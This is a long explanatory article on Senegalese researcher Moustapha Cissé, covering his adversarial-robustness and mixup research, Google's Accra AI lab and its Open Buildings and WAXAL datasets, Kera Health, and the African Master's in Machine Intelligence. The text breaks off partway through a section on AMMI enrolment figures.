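# Moustapha Cissé, Google's Accra AI lab and the African Master's in Machine Intelligence

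## Who is Moustapha Cissé, and what has he worked on and argued for?

Moustapha Cissé is a Senegalese machine-learning researcher who helped set up two artificial intelligence institutions in Africa. One is Google's AI research centre in Accra, Ghana (the Accra lab), which Google announced in June 2018 and opened in April 2019 with Cissé as its first head. The other is the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI), a fully funded one-year degree that he founded in 2018.

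AMMI is a degree run by the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), a network of postgraduate centres that began in South Africa in 2003 and now also has campuses in Senegal, Ghana, Cameroon and Rwanda. For several years Cissé ran both the degree and Google's Accra AI lab, while Google and Facebook paid for the degree. He has since left Google. He still teaches at AIMS, but his main job is now at Kera Health Platforms, a health-technology company in Senegal.

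### Career

Cissé studied mathematics and physics at Gaston Berger University in Senegal, then earned a doctorate in machine learning at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris. In 2004, when he was 19, he fell seriously ill. Koba (2024), in *Moustapha Cisse Harnesses AI for Healthcare*, traces the idea for Kera to that illness. Cissé has said the illness showed him the limits of an under-resourced health system, according to allAfrica's *Moustapha Cissé dans le classement TIME des 100 personnalités les plus influentes* (2026), a story from the Senegalese state news agency.

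His first research post was at Facebook AI Research. He then went to Google to start the Accra lab and stayed until 2022, according to the World Governments Summit's speaker biography, *Moustapha Cissé*. He founded Kera in 2023. He has held his AIMS post alongside these later jobs. The World Bank's *Moustapha Cisse, Founder and CEO of Kera Health Platforms* lists him as a professor of machine learning at AIMS and the director of AMMI.

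His best-known papers date from 2017, when he was at Facebook. Three of them deal with how a network that scores very well on its test images can still make mistakes when someone changes an image slightly.

### Research on reliable models

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person barely notices, yet a trained model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker can add a faint, computed pattern to a photograph of a bus so that a classifier labels it an ostrich. An image built to fool one network often fools another, so an attacker may not need access to the target network. The usual remedy in 2017 was adversarial training, in which developers generate such images during training and teach the network to label them correctly.

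Cissé, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to remove the sensitivity from the network itself. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Take an image x and an altered copy x′, and measure the distance between them. A layer's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most by which the layer can multiply such a distance. Since each layer works on the output of the one before, the limits multiply too:

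‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ × ‖x − x′‖

Suppose a network has ten layers and each can double a distance. A change of size 0.01 in the image can then grow to 0.01 × 2¹⁰, or about 10, at the output. If no layer can stretch distances, the change at the output is never more than 0.01, however many layers there are. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the attacker has to close the gap between the top score and the runner-up. Without stretching, each score can move by at most 0.01, so the gap can shrink by at most 0.02, and any image with a wider gap keeps its label.

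Holding the layers to this limit during training takes some work. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant L is W's largest singular value, which is the most that W can lengthen any vector. The method keeps all the singular values near 1, which makes W approximately a "Parseval tight frame", the counterpart of an orthogonal matrix for matrices that are not square. After each ordinary training step it applies a small correction:

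W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

Here β is a small positive number. The correction changes a singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which lowers values above 1 and raises values below 1. Residual networks add a layer's input to its output, and the sum of two maps that do not stretch distances can still double them. Parseval networks instead take a weighted average of the two, which does not stretch distances.

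The networks matched the best accuracy of the time on ordinary test images and did notably better than standard networks on adversarial ones. They also trained faster. However, a network can satisfy the limit perfectly and still leave only a tiny gap between scores for many images, and the guarantee protects those images very little.

Mixup, from later in 2017, is simpler and has had a much longer life. Hongyi Zhang, Cissé, Yann Dauphin and David Lopez-Paz proposed it in *mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization*. Instead of training a network only on real examples, the method also trains it on blends of two:

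x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are two training images, y₁ and y₂ are their labels, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method draws at random for each blend. Say x₁ is a cat, x₂ is a dog and λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture has brightness 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170 in the blend. The label "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1), so the blend's label is (0.7, 0.3).

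The network is therefore trained to output "70 per cent cat, 30 per cent dog". The standard training penalty (cross-entropy) is about 0.61 for that output and about 1.39 for a confident "99 per cent cat". Over many blends, the network learns to change its output gradually between examples, where an ordinary network's output may jump. This is similar to the Parseval idea but less strict. The four researchers reported better accuracy on several image, speech and tabular datasets, less memorising of wrong labels, and more resistance to adversarial examples.

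I would put least weight on the last of those, or rather, anyone worried about security should.

Mixup controls a model's behavior on the straight lines between training examples, but an attacker can change an input in any other direction. The method stayed in use because it takes little extra computation and usually improves accuracy, rather than because it stops attacks, and it became a routine part of training image classifiers.

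The third line of work cleaned the image before classification and left the network unchanged. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), with Cissé as third author, tested several ways to remove an attacker's faint pattern. Some were ordinary operations, such as JPEG compression or using fewer levels of brightness. The two more elaborate methods were total variance minimisation, which drops pixels at random and rebuilds the picture as smoothly as it can, and image quilting, which reassembles the picture from small patches of clean images. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best defence stopped 60 per cent of strong "gray-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows the network but not the defence, and 90 per cent of strong "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows even less.

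Guo and colleagues attributed this to the fact that quilting and variance minimisation have no usable gradient and behave randomly. Most attacks use the gradient to work out which small change to each pixel will do the most damage. The randomness also prevents an attacker from predicting exactly what the two methods will do to an image.

Within months, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got round both properties in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They first reproduced the good results, with the strongest versions keeping over 60 per cent accuracy under the original attacks. Then they attacked with full knowledge of the defence. To get round the missing slope, they ran the real transformation forwards and used a smooth substitute when working backwards. Leaving the image unchanged is a good enough substitute, since a cleaned image looks much like the original. To get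 round the randomness, they averaged the slope over many random runs. Accuracy fell to zero. The 60 and 90 per cent figures still apply to attackers who do not know about the defence, but it is unwise to rely on a defence that works only while it stays secret.

A later paper on cleaning images, *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019), describes this kind of defence, known as input transformation, as unsuccessful up to then, and proposes a new version. In 2022, Francesco Croce and colleagues tested a range of defences that adjust themselves when an image arrives, and found none that clearly beat an ordinary, fixed defence.

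As of 2025, researchers still cited Parseval networks, though mostly as a precursor to later work. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists them and repeats their original results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites them along with newer work such as RobustBench, a public benchmark for defences, and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that alterations below a certain size cannot change it. This defence also relies on randomness, but its protection comes from a proof and does not depend on confusing the attacker. It reduces accuracy somewhat and covers only small alterations. Adversarial training, the mainstream approach in 2017, remains the main practical alternative, but it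 too leaves classifiers much less accurate on altered images than on untouched ones.

### Public views

Cissé's public statements are about who AI is for and who should build it. *Moustapha Cisse*, a biography from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a health-statistics centre in the United States, describes him as committed to "an axiological Artificial Intelligence" that improves the lives of those who need it most. Axiology is the branch of philosophy that studies value, and Cissé uses "axiological" to mean AI designed around explicit human values. allAfrica describes this as an approach to AI based on values and at the service of the population.

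Most people who build AI would agree with some version of this statement of purpose. It is harder to decide which values count when they conflict, and then to turn them into something a developer can train or test for. A health insurer's system, for instance, may have to trade quick approval against the risk of paying false claims, and the phrase "human values" does not settle how much risk to accept. Cissé's version offers some guidance because it gives priority to the people whom existing technology serves worst.

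That priority leads to his second view, that Africans should design their own technology and not always import it. One of his reasons is practical. Tech In Africa's *Moustapha Cissé Pioneering AI for African Progress* reports that he sees AI as a tool for the continent's particular problems in health care, farming and education, and thinks its built-in biases need to be removed. Another reason is his conviction, reported in AIMS Senegal's *AIMS Network Celebrates Moustapha Cissé’s Inclusion in the TIME100 Most Influential People* (2026), that world-class research can and must happen in Africa.

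The point about bias fits well with his technical work, although this connection is an inference and he is not on record as drawing it. *Parseval Networks* treats adversarial examples partly as a warning about what happens when the data a model is used on differ slightly from its training data. The difference would be much bigger for a medical model trained in Paris and used in rural Senegal. Mixup would not help much, because it only creates examples between ones already collected. Someone has to collect the missing examples, and local researchers are better placed to notice what is missing.

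It is less clear that the whole system must be local. A team in Dakar can gather Senegalese data and adapt a model that a foreign company trained, which may be a cheaper way to get something useful. Cissé's own work mixes local and foreign elements. American companies paid for AMMI at the start, and in IFC's *Interview with Moustapha Cissé* (2024) he describes privacy rules for health data that follow European standards. (IFC is the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies.) His position makes most sense as a claim that local people should choose the problem and have the skill to solve it, even if money and standards come from elsewhere.

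Third, he argues in the same interview that it is impossible to train enough health workers for Africa, whose population is expected to double in 25 years. He says doctors, pharmacists and insurers will therefore need AI-based tools to digitise and exchange patient information.

The figures support the first half of this, at least for an ambitious target. Senegal has about 10 doctors per 100,000 people, while France and the United States each have over 200. To reach 200 in 25 years with twice the population, Senegal would need 40 times its current number of doctors, so the workforce would have to grow by about 16 per cent a year, net of retirement and emigration. The United Nations' 2024 projections have Africa's population growing by about two-thirds by 2050 rather than doubling, but that only lowers the required rate to about 15 per cent, which no plausible expansion of medical schools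 could achieve.

A smaller target looks different:

| Doctors per 100,000 people after 25 years | Growth needed in the number of doctors, if the population doubles |
|---|---|
| 10 (no change) | about 3% a year |
| 50 | about 10% a year |
| 200 | about 16% a year |

Reaching fifty would be hard, but it would be five times better than today, and most of the improvement would come from training. It is fair to call catching up with France "impossible", but the word is too strong for making a large improvement.

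The second half of the argument, that AI can make up the difference, does not follow from the ratios. If paperwork takes a quarter of a doctor's day and software removes all of it, ten doctors can do the work of about 13. For ten doctors to do the work of 200, machines would have to do 95 per cent of the work, including examining and treating patients. The tools Cissé describes to IFC, which share records among clinics, pharmacies and insurers, are much closer to removing paperwork. They could be very worthwhile, since a patient whose records are lost or whose insurer will not pay may get no care even where there is a doctor. But the shortage is also a reason to train more nurses and community health workers, who take less time to train than doctors.

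### Kera and public roles

Cissé founded Kera Health Platforms in 2023 with Papa Sow, a former head of the telephone company MTN in Guinea, and Hosam Mattar, a former senior medical manager for the insurer AXA in Africa. The company's platform combines medical files, laboratory results, prescriptions and insurance data, and checks them against one another.

allAfrica reports that in June 2025 IFC approved an investment of up to about $10 million. The money is for Kera's expansion in the West African Economic and Monetary Union, the group of countries that share the CFA franc in that region, and for health insurance products that reach more people. An approval "up to" a sum is a ceiling, and Kera may have received less. IFC's interest was not new: an earlier press release from IFC had already presented an investment in Kera as part of its digital health strategy. IFC is therefore a backer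 of the company as well as the publisher of the 2024 interview.

AIMS Senegal reports that Sura, Kera's insurance service, which people can reach through WhatsApp, has cut the time to approve a claim from 120 days to 30 seconds. It gives no source for these figures and mentions no outside evaluation, and the figures appear in an article congratulating Cissé, who founded its own master's degree.

The claim could be true. Nobody works on one claim for 120 days, so nearly all of that time must have been waiting, and an automatic check can eliminate a queue. The two numbers don't show how many claims get the 30-second answer, whether 120 days was typical or a bad case, or how soon the clinic receives its money. Error rates matter as much as speed, since a system can be very fast by approving or refusing nearly everything. Cissé's old research subject is somewhat relevant here, because some people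 who file insurance claims have a reason to shape them to get past the software.

Cissé also works on public policy as a member of Senegal's national digital council, the Conseil national du Numérique. In August 2026, *TIME* magazine named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI, in the "Leaders" category, which also included Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei. The magazine singled out his work at Kera.

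## Who has led Google's Accra lab, and what has it produced?

### Founding

Google announced the Accra lab on 13 June 2018 in *Google AI in Ghana*, a blog post by Cissé and Jeff Dean, who led the Google Brain research group (Dean and Cisse, 2018). They promised a centre that would do machine-learning research, work with local universities and talk to policy makers about uses of AI. They hoped to make progress in health care, agriculture and education.

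Accra was a slightly surprising choice, since Nairobi and Lagos were better known for technology. Dean told Quartz that Google picked it for its local universities, a nearby AIMS campus and the company's experience in Ghana, where it had started building a fibre-optic network in 2015. A Google representative later told Techpoint Africa that there were no strong factors behind the choice and that the company was spreading its projects evenly across the continent. Dean was much closer to the decision, so his account probably deserves more weight. The link with AIMS also mattered later, because the lab hired AMMI graduates and Google signed a research agreement with AIMS Ghana in 2022.

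The lab was due to open in 2018 but opened in April 2019. At the opening, Cissé gave diagnosing crop disease as an example of what it might work on, according to The Express Tribune's *Google takes on 'Africa's challenges' with first AI centre in Ghana* (2019). According to Financial Afrik, he had a team of about ten researchers from countries such as Israel, the United States and Canada, and he told reporters that the lab was training many people in Ghana to join them. The first AI residents, early-career researchers on fixed-term paid posts, arrived the same year.

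### Heads of the lab

Koba calls Cissé a co-founder of the lab, which is reasonable if it means he built the team. But the lab was a Google project, and Matias, in *How AI is helping African communities and businesses* (2022), credits Dean with championing it.

Sources disagree on when Cissé stopped running the lab. His World Governments Summit biography gives 2022, while Koba gives June 2023. The earlier date seems more likely, because speakers usually supply or approve their own biographies and Cissé founded Kera in 2023. He may have handed over the lab in 2022 and stayed at Google for some months, which would explain both dates, but that is a guess.

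Jason Hickey in Accra and Aisha Walcott-Bryant in Nairobi later co-led Google Research Africa, according to Techpoint Africa's *5 problems Google is solving with AI in Africa*. The article is undated, but it must be later than May 2023 because it mentions a version of Open Buildings that Google produced that month. Hickey is a software engineer who taught at the California Institute of Technology before joining Google in 2008. Walcott-Bryant has a doctorate from MIT with a focus on robotics and AI, and worked at IBM Research Africa until she moved to Google in 2022.

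Walcott-Bryant now appears to hold the top post, Head of Google Research Africa. GeoAI Africa's *Keynote Announcement* (2024) described her as head of Google Research Kenya in June 2024, but by July 2025 she was signing with the wider title. Digital Times Nigeria quoted her under the same title in early 2026.

The team has stayed small. Google Research's *Africa team* lists "20+ members" across Accra and Nairobi, including engineers, programme managers and residents as well as researchers. This count may be out of date, because Google has since closed the residency.

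### Open Buildings

The lab's best-known product is Open Buildings, a public dataset of building outlines that its researchers used machine learning to trace from satellite images. Where a census is old or missing, the number of houses helps estimate how many people live in a place, and so how much vaccine to send there or how many households a flood has hit.

*Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, and *Mapping Africa's Buildings with Satellite Imagery* (Quinn, 2021) explains it more plainly. Cissé and Yann Dauphin, who had helped him invent mixup, were among the first paper's ten authors.

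The images show the ground at 50 centimetres per pixel, so a hut three metres wide is only six pixels across. People first labelled 1.75 million buildings by hand in 100,000 images. A round thatched roof looks much like a tree from above, so labellers had to look for paths, clearings and shadows to tell the two apart. They also had to distinguish homes from outbuildings such as grain stores, and decide where one building ended and the next began in a dense row.

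The team then trained a U-Net, a fairly compact type of network that shrinks an image to take in the surroundings and enlarges it again to recover the detail. The network scores each pixel by how likely it is to belong to a building. Software then keeps the pixels that score above a cut-off, treats each connected patch as one building, and simplifies the patch's edge into a polygon.

Grouping pixels this way is a problem in crowded settlements, where a thin line of misclassified pixels can join two houses into one. Early versions of the model produced blobs, so the team increased the training penalty for mistakes near the edges of buildings, especially in the narrow gaps between neighbours.

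To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each detected outline with the hand-made one. They divided the area the two shapes share by the total area they cover, and counted a detection as correct if the result was at least 0.5. This is strict for a small building. If the model draws the three-metre hut at the right size but one metre too far east, the shapes share 6 of the 12 square metres they cover, and the detection only just passes.

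The overall score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding most of the real buildings without inventing false ones. To see which parts of the training mattered, the team switched them off one at a time:

| Change to the training | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Without extra weight on edges | −0.33 |
| Without mixup | −0.12 |
| Without first training on ImageNet photographs | −0.07 |
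| With self-training added | +0.06 |

Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples. It was originally a method for labelling whole images, so the team had to adapt it to label pixels. It helped because even 100,000 images cannot cover all of Africa's terrain, weather and light, and a network tends to memorise the images it is trained on. The images came from across the continent, so blending them produced many useful intermediate examples.

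For self-training, the team started with 100 million unlabelled images and selected 8.7 million that mostly contained buildings. The best existing model, the "teacher", marked the buildings in them, and a new "student" model learned to give similar answers on altered copies of the same images. The student made fewer false detections than the teacher and drew sharper outlines.

The team ran the finished model on 8.6 billion image tiles covering 19.4 million square kilometres, or 64 per cent of Africa, and found 516 million buildings. The third version of the dataset, from 2023, has 1.8 billion buildings across Africa, South and South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. Each entry gives the building's outline, a location code and a confidence score, but not what the building is used for.

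Google Research's *Open Buildings* describes several errors in the model's output. The model mistakes rocks and vegetation for buildings, merges houses that touch, and misses homes built from local natural materials in deserts and rural areas. It can also misplace tall buildings, because it traces the roof, whose position in the image shifts with the satellite's angle. In some places the newest available image was several years old.

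Users can choose their own confidence cut-off, and for each area Google suggests one at which about 90 per cent of the detections should be real. A planner who applies it and is left with 100,000 outlines in a district should still expect about 10,000 false ones, and will also lose some real buildings that scored below the cut-off.

An addition in 2024 partly addressed the problem of old images. *Open Buildings 2.5D Temporal dataset tracks building changes across the Global South* (Quinn, 2024) describes yearly maps for 2016 to 2023 made from images taken by the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, which photograph every place about every five days. The pixels are 10 metres wide, so most houses are smaller than one pixel. However, the satellites photograph the ground from a slightly different position on each pass, and the model can recover much of the missing detail by combining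 images from up to 32 passes. It scored 78.3 per cent on a measure of overlap with the true buildings, compared with 85.3 per cent for the model that uses sharp images.

The new maps also estimate building heights, with an average error of 1.5 metres. That figure may not apply in Africa, because the height data used for training came mainly from the United States and Europe, and the team could only make spot checks elsewhere. The model can also miss very small shelters, as it did with a group of tents in Somalia, which is a serious weakness in a dataset meant partly for humanitarian work.

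Many organisations use the data. Graham and Diack (2024) report in *Open Buildings* that the research group WorldPop uses it to help produce population estimates that governments and UN agencies rely on, and that WorldPop's partners in Nigeria have used it to find children who had missed routine vaccinations. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, used it to decide which rural areas most needed electricity. Walcott-Bryant and Matias (2025) report in *5 ways we’re bringing AI innovations to people across Africa* that Rwanda's health ministry and the company SAND Technologies used it to choose sites for health facilities.

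All of these examples come from Google, and they show that people use the data but not how much it improved their decisions. One check would be to compare how many unvaccinated children health workers found with the new maps and with the old ones.

### Weather, food and speech

The lab's rain forecasts have probably reached more people directly than anything else it has done. Since March 2025, Google Search has shown users across Africa a rain forecast for the next 12 hours in 15-minute steps, at a resolution of about five kilometres. Google's model, MetNet, learns from past satellite images and ground observations how rain tends to develop. It can then produce a forecast much faster than conventional methods, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere and need a lot of computing. Teams in Accra and Nairobi helped bring MetNet to Africa.

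Walcott-Bryant and Matias call the forecasts highly accurate but give no error rates. Error rates by region would be useful because Africa has far fewer ground stations than Europe or North America, which makes forecasts there harder to check.

Food-insecurity forecasting is at an earlier stage. William Ogallo, a scientist on the team, told Techpoint Africa that existing warning systems depend on regular expert surveys, which are slow to extend to new countries. His team wants to predict hunger from weather, economic data and Google search data. Techpoint Africa described this work as still in development, along with a project to predict where locusts will breed. Google's main news on the subject since then has been a grant, described below. One worry is that search data may be weakest for the hungriest people, who are often the least likely to have a phone and a data connection.

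The founding aims in education and health have led to smaller projects. Google's first test of a model that assesses pupils' answers involved 3,500 students in seven Ghanaian high schools, and a second phase began in July 2025 with 5,000 students in 13 schools. Google also mapped how easily women can reach emergency obstetric care, in Nigeria in 2023 and in Ghana in 2025.

The strongest recent results are in speech. Most speech-recognition software works badly in African languages because there are so few recordings to train it on. WAXAL, a public collection of recordings meant to fill this gap, launched in early 2026 with 21 languages and now covers 27, which together have over 100 million speakers.

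*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech dataset made with five African partner organisations. For speech recognition, the partners asked people to describe pictures in their own language, which produces more natural speech than reading from a script. They recorded over 14,000 hours in 19 languages and paid local experts to transcribe about 2,340 of those hours. Another 247 hours of studio recordings are for building synthetic voices.

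The researchers then measured the errors of three existing speech models before and after extra training on WAXAL. They tested the models on speakers who were not in the training data. The standard measure divides the number of wrong, missing or added words by the number of words spoken, so a model that adds many words can make more than 100 errors per 100 words spoken.

| Model | Errors per 100 words before | Errors per 100 words after |
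|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Large-v3 (OpenAI) | 123 | 51 |
| Gemma 3n 2B (Google) | 98 | 43 |
| MMS-1B-all (Meta) | 51 | 42 |

The paper puts the improvement in Meta's model at 17 per cent, which slightly understates WAXAL's effect. Meta's original model could not handle two of the languages, Dagbani and Ikposo, so they count only in the "after" figure. On the 17 languages in both figures, errors fall to about 40 per 100 words, an improvement of about 22 per cent.

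Forty errors per 100 words is still far too many for dictation, but it is less bad than it sounds. Many of these languages build long words from several parts, and one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. After training, Meta's model got only about 12 per cent of characters wrong.

The averages also hide some failures. On Malagasy, OpenAI's model went from producing gibberish to repeating the same word, while Google's model made only 23 errors per 100 words. Anyone building a Malagasy service would do better to start with a model other than OpenAI's, and they can use WAXAL to find that out in advance.

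### The Community Center and Google's later spending

In July 2025 Google also opened an AI Community Center in Accra. The lab employs researchers, while the center hosts workshops, research exchanges and events for students, developers, entrepreneurs, artists and civil society groups, according to Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally*.

Google announced $37 million for African AI on the same day, including some money that it had already committed but not made public:

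| Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Collaborative: Food Security, for African researchers and non-profits | $25 million |
| AI education and online safety in four countries | $7 million |
| Masakhane African Languages AI Hub | $3 million |
| AI institutes at the University of Pretoria and Wits University | $1 million each |

These grants add up to the full $37 million, so the total apparently excludes the cost of the center and of Google's own researchers.

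In March 2026, *Broadening advanced AI education across Africa* (Eusebe and Yeh, 2026) announced $4 million to train lecturers and give them teaching materials. In November, Google chose ten start-ups for an Applied AI Lab in Accra, out of thousands in at least 45 African countries (*Google Names 10 African AI Startups for Lab*, The Rio Times, 2026). This is a programme for companies and is separate from the research lab. In July 2026, Google said it had passed its target of investing $1 billion in Africa (*Google has exceeded $1bn Africa investment target*, Bizcommunity). That target covered digital projects in general, including internet connections, so it gives little idea of what the company spends on research.

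Abdoulaye Diack, a programme manager on the team, confirmed in Techpoint Africa's *Google is expanding WAXAL beyond 21 languages* (2026) that Google has ended its AI residency, which mattered to young researchers. Google now hires student researchers from across the continent instead. This gives people in more countries a chance to join, but a student post is a weaker substitute for a two-year research job, especially for someone who has already graduated.

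### Does the lab serve Google or Africa?

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, made the best-known case against projects of this kind in her essay "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" (2020). She argues that Western technology companies gain power over African societies by supplying them with digital systems, and that these imported systems hold back local ones. One of her examples, a Facebook project to map Africa's population from satellite images, closely resembles Open Buildings. She thinks Facebook's project gave the company self-appointed authority to produce knowledge about the continent.

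Google has commercial reasons to be in Africa. When the lab opened, Daniel Ives, a technology analyst in New York, told the AFP news agency that companies like Google and Facebook had a clear opportunity to stake out a growing market. The lab's mapping work has also quadrupled the number of African buildings on Google Maps, to over 250 million.

But a company can profit from research that also helps other people, so the more useful test is whether Africans can use the results without Google's permission. Vota (2026) offers a good version of this test in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, where he argues for AI that runs on a worker's own handset and that Washington can't turn off by directive.

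Anyone can download the whole Open Buildings dataset under an open licence, and a ministry that has a copy can keep using it if Google stops supporting it. Updating it is harder, because the dataset does not include the high-resolution satellite images used to make it. A ministry that wanted to remap a city after it had grown would have to obtain new images and run its own model.

WAXAL does better still, because the African partners, among them Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana, led the collection and kept ownership of the recordings. Other researchers, at CMU Africa, LyngualLabs and MBZUAI, have already used the data to test and adapt speech recognition in 19 languages (Olufemi, Babatunde et al., 2026, *WaxalNet*). Google can use the recordings too, and has far more computing power to exploit them than a start-up in Kampala, but the project is hard to describe as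 taking data out of Africa.

The rain forecasts fail the test because they appear inside Google Search, and a farmer or weather service that depended on them would have no alternative if Google withdrew them.

Birhane's objection is stronger on the question of who decides. Google chooses which problems the lab works on. It also leaves conflict zones out of Open Buildings to protect the people there, a sensible precaution, but one it takes on behalf of people who have no vote in it. Google could also close the residency at any time.

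With some 20 people in two cities, the lab is too small to set the agenda for African research, and most African researchers will never work with it. Google's grants could have more influence. A $25 million fund for food security gives researchers elsewhere a good reason to work on the subject, even if they would not have chosen it themselves. Food security is a worthy subject, so the harm may be slight, but the risk would grow if few other funders offered as much money.

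Some Google staff share the concern about dependence. Prince Mireku, a Google co-author of the WAXAL paper, organised a workshop on building AI agents in Africa without relying on frontier models, according to Google Research (2026). The workshop took place at the August 2026 Deep Learning Indaba, an annual meeting of African machine-learning researchers that Google sponsors.

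## How does the African Master's in Machine Intelligence work?

### Why Cissé and AIMS founded it

Cissé wanted AMMI to change who does machine-learning research. When AIMS announced the degree in 2018, he said that the people advancing the field were few and unrepresentative of the world. He argued in ITWeb Africa's *Facebook, Google plug into new African Master's in Machine Intelligence* that this mattered because "the challenges we choose to work on are strongly influenced by our backgrounds". Neil Turok, the physicist who founded AIMS, expected graduates to go into industry, government and science in Africa, and saw the degree as a first step towards preparing the continent for quantum technology.

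Facebook made a similar argument in *African Masters in Machine Intelligence* (2018), writing that a more diverse group of researchers would produce technology that better represents the world's needs. It also gave a more commercial reason, that it wanted a more diverse "talent pipeline". The company promised $4 million over several years and lecturers from its own laboratories, and hoped to reach hundreds of students.

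Teaching began in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2018. At the launch, the chief executive of AIMS told reporters that no university had ever provided such training, according to *Why Africa pioneer master’s programme in machine intelligence came to Rwanda*, a newspaper article that AMMI reposted.

That claim goes too far. Carnegie Mellon University already taught computing at master's level in Kigali, and AIMS Senegal had run a work-based master's since 2015, which later added a big data option. One of AMMI's first students had taken an introductory AI course during a computer science master's. MacKay, in *How a Masters programme in machine intelligence*, more fairly calls AMMI Africa's first "dedicated" master's in the subject, though the diploma is officially in mathematical sciences, with a specialisation in machine intelligence. AMMI was new in offering a full year of machine learning, free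 to students from anywhere on the continent, with well-known researchers as lecturers.

### Getting in

Applicants need a bachelor's degree in mathematics, computer science, computer engineering or electrical engineering, usually with an average of at least a B, according to AMMI's *Admissions*. The application is free and requires three references, a personal statement and some evidence of interest in machine learning, such as a course or a project.

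AIMS (2026) sets an age limit of 27 for applicants, with exceptions for parents, refugees and people whose education was interrupted by war or illness. It selects students based on academic excellence, diversity and equity. Candidates can interview in French, but AMMI teaches only in English, so a student from Chad or Benin may have to learn a hard subject in a third language.

Every admitted student receives a full scholarship. Jérémie Mabiala, who came to AMMI from pure mathematics, writes in *African Masters in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) Scholarship* that his covered tuition, accommodation and living expenses. In return, students agree to mentor an undergraduate at their old university during the year, and an AMMI student after they graduate.

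AMMI's first intake took 31 students from over 1,000 applicants, or about 3 per cent, according to Gormely (2020) in *Vector hosts internship program for African machine learning students*. AMMI now gives an acceptance rate of 6 per cent on its home page, without saying which years it covers.

### A student's year

The course lasts about ten months and starts with a bootcamp, because students arrive with very different backgrounds. Some may never have written a serious program, and others may have forgotten linear algebra. In the 2019–20 bootcamp, students studied data structures and basic machine learning, along with PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main software libraries for building neural networks.

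After that come the taught courses. *AMMI- 2019/2020 list of Courses*, a student's record of that year, has 15 of them:

| Area | Courses in 2019–20 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and foundations | Mathematics of machine learning, foundations of machine learning, optimisation, matrix and tensor factorisation |
| Probability | Bayesian inference, probabilistic graphical models |
| Learning methods | Deep learning, kernel methods, reinforcement learning |
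| Language | Three courses, from representing words as numbers to chatbots |
| Vision | Two courses, from classifying images to understanding video |
| Applications | Computational biology |

This is a demanding list for one year. Students learned older theory and then-recent methods, including GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. The biology course also covered Covid.

Most lecturers are visitors who come for a few weeks. At AIMS Senegal, students take two subjects at a time in three-week blocks, with lectures in the morning, problem-solving and computing in the afternoon, and extra tutorials in the evening, according to AIMS Senegal's *Annual Report 2021* (2023). At that rate, 15 courses take about 24 weeks, which leaves roughly four months for the bootcamp, breaks and each student's supervised final research project.

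The short blocks let the program recruit lecturers who have full-time jobs elsewhere. In *Sabbatical Reflections*, Deisenroth describes spending four months in Kigali while on leave from Imperial College London. He taught the first cohort the mathematics behind simple methods such as linear regression, so they would understand why an algorithm works and what it assumes. Richard Zemel, then research director of the Vector Institute in Toronto, and his colleague Toniann Pitassi also taught that year, along with two of the institute's graduate students.

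More recent lecturers include Jean-Philippe Vert on kernel methods and Laurens van der Maaten on computer vision. Van der Maaten co-authored Cissé's 2017 paper on cleaning adversarial images. Cissé still teaches. He gave Mabiala's cohort a course on statistical learning theory and deep learning, which *Foundation of Machine Learning* describes.

The drawback is that the courses move quickly. Fadel Thior, a student in the first cohort, told Gormely that lecturers would "tell you something and it can take a week to digest". That week is a third of a three-week course, and the lecturer flies home when the course ends.

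The main remedy is resident tutors, who live on campus with the students, attend the lectures and help with coursework. AIMS Senegal recruits mostly people with doctorates as tutors, but AMMI also uses its own graduates. In *Resident tutor fellowship at AIMS Senegal*, Mabiala describes staying on after finishing the degree to run bootcamps in Python, PyTorch and linear algebra. Recent graduates know less than postdoctoral researchers but probably remember better where beginners get stuck.

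### How many students, and where?

AMMI has moved twice and become much smaller:

| Intake | Campus | Students | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Kigali, Rwanda | 31 | 42% |
| 2019–20 | Kigali and Accra, Ghana | 77 | 32% |
| 2021 | Mbour, Senegal | 39 | 33% |
| 2022 | Mbour | 35 | Not published |
| 2023 | Mbour | Not published | Not published |
| 2024 | Mbour | 15 | Not published |
| 2025 | Mbour | About 15 | Not published |

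The last two figures come from Mabiala, as a student and then as a tutor, and the others from AIMS and its lecturers.

Sources differ slightly on the size of the first cohort. Deisenroth gives 31 students from 11 countries, 42 per cent of them women. A few months later, AIMS gave 30 students from 10 countries, 43 per cent of them women. Both percentages correspond to 13 women, so the most likely explanation is that one man, the only student from his country, left during the year.

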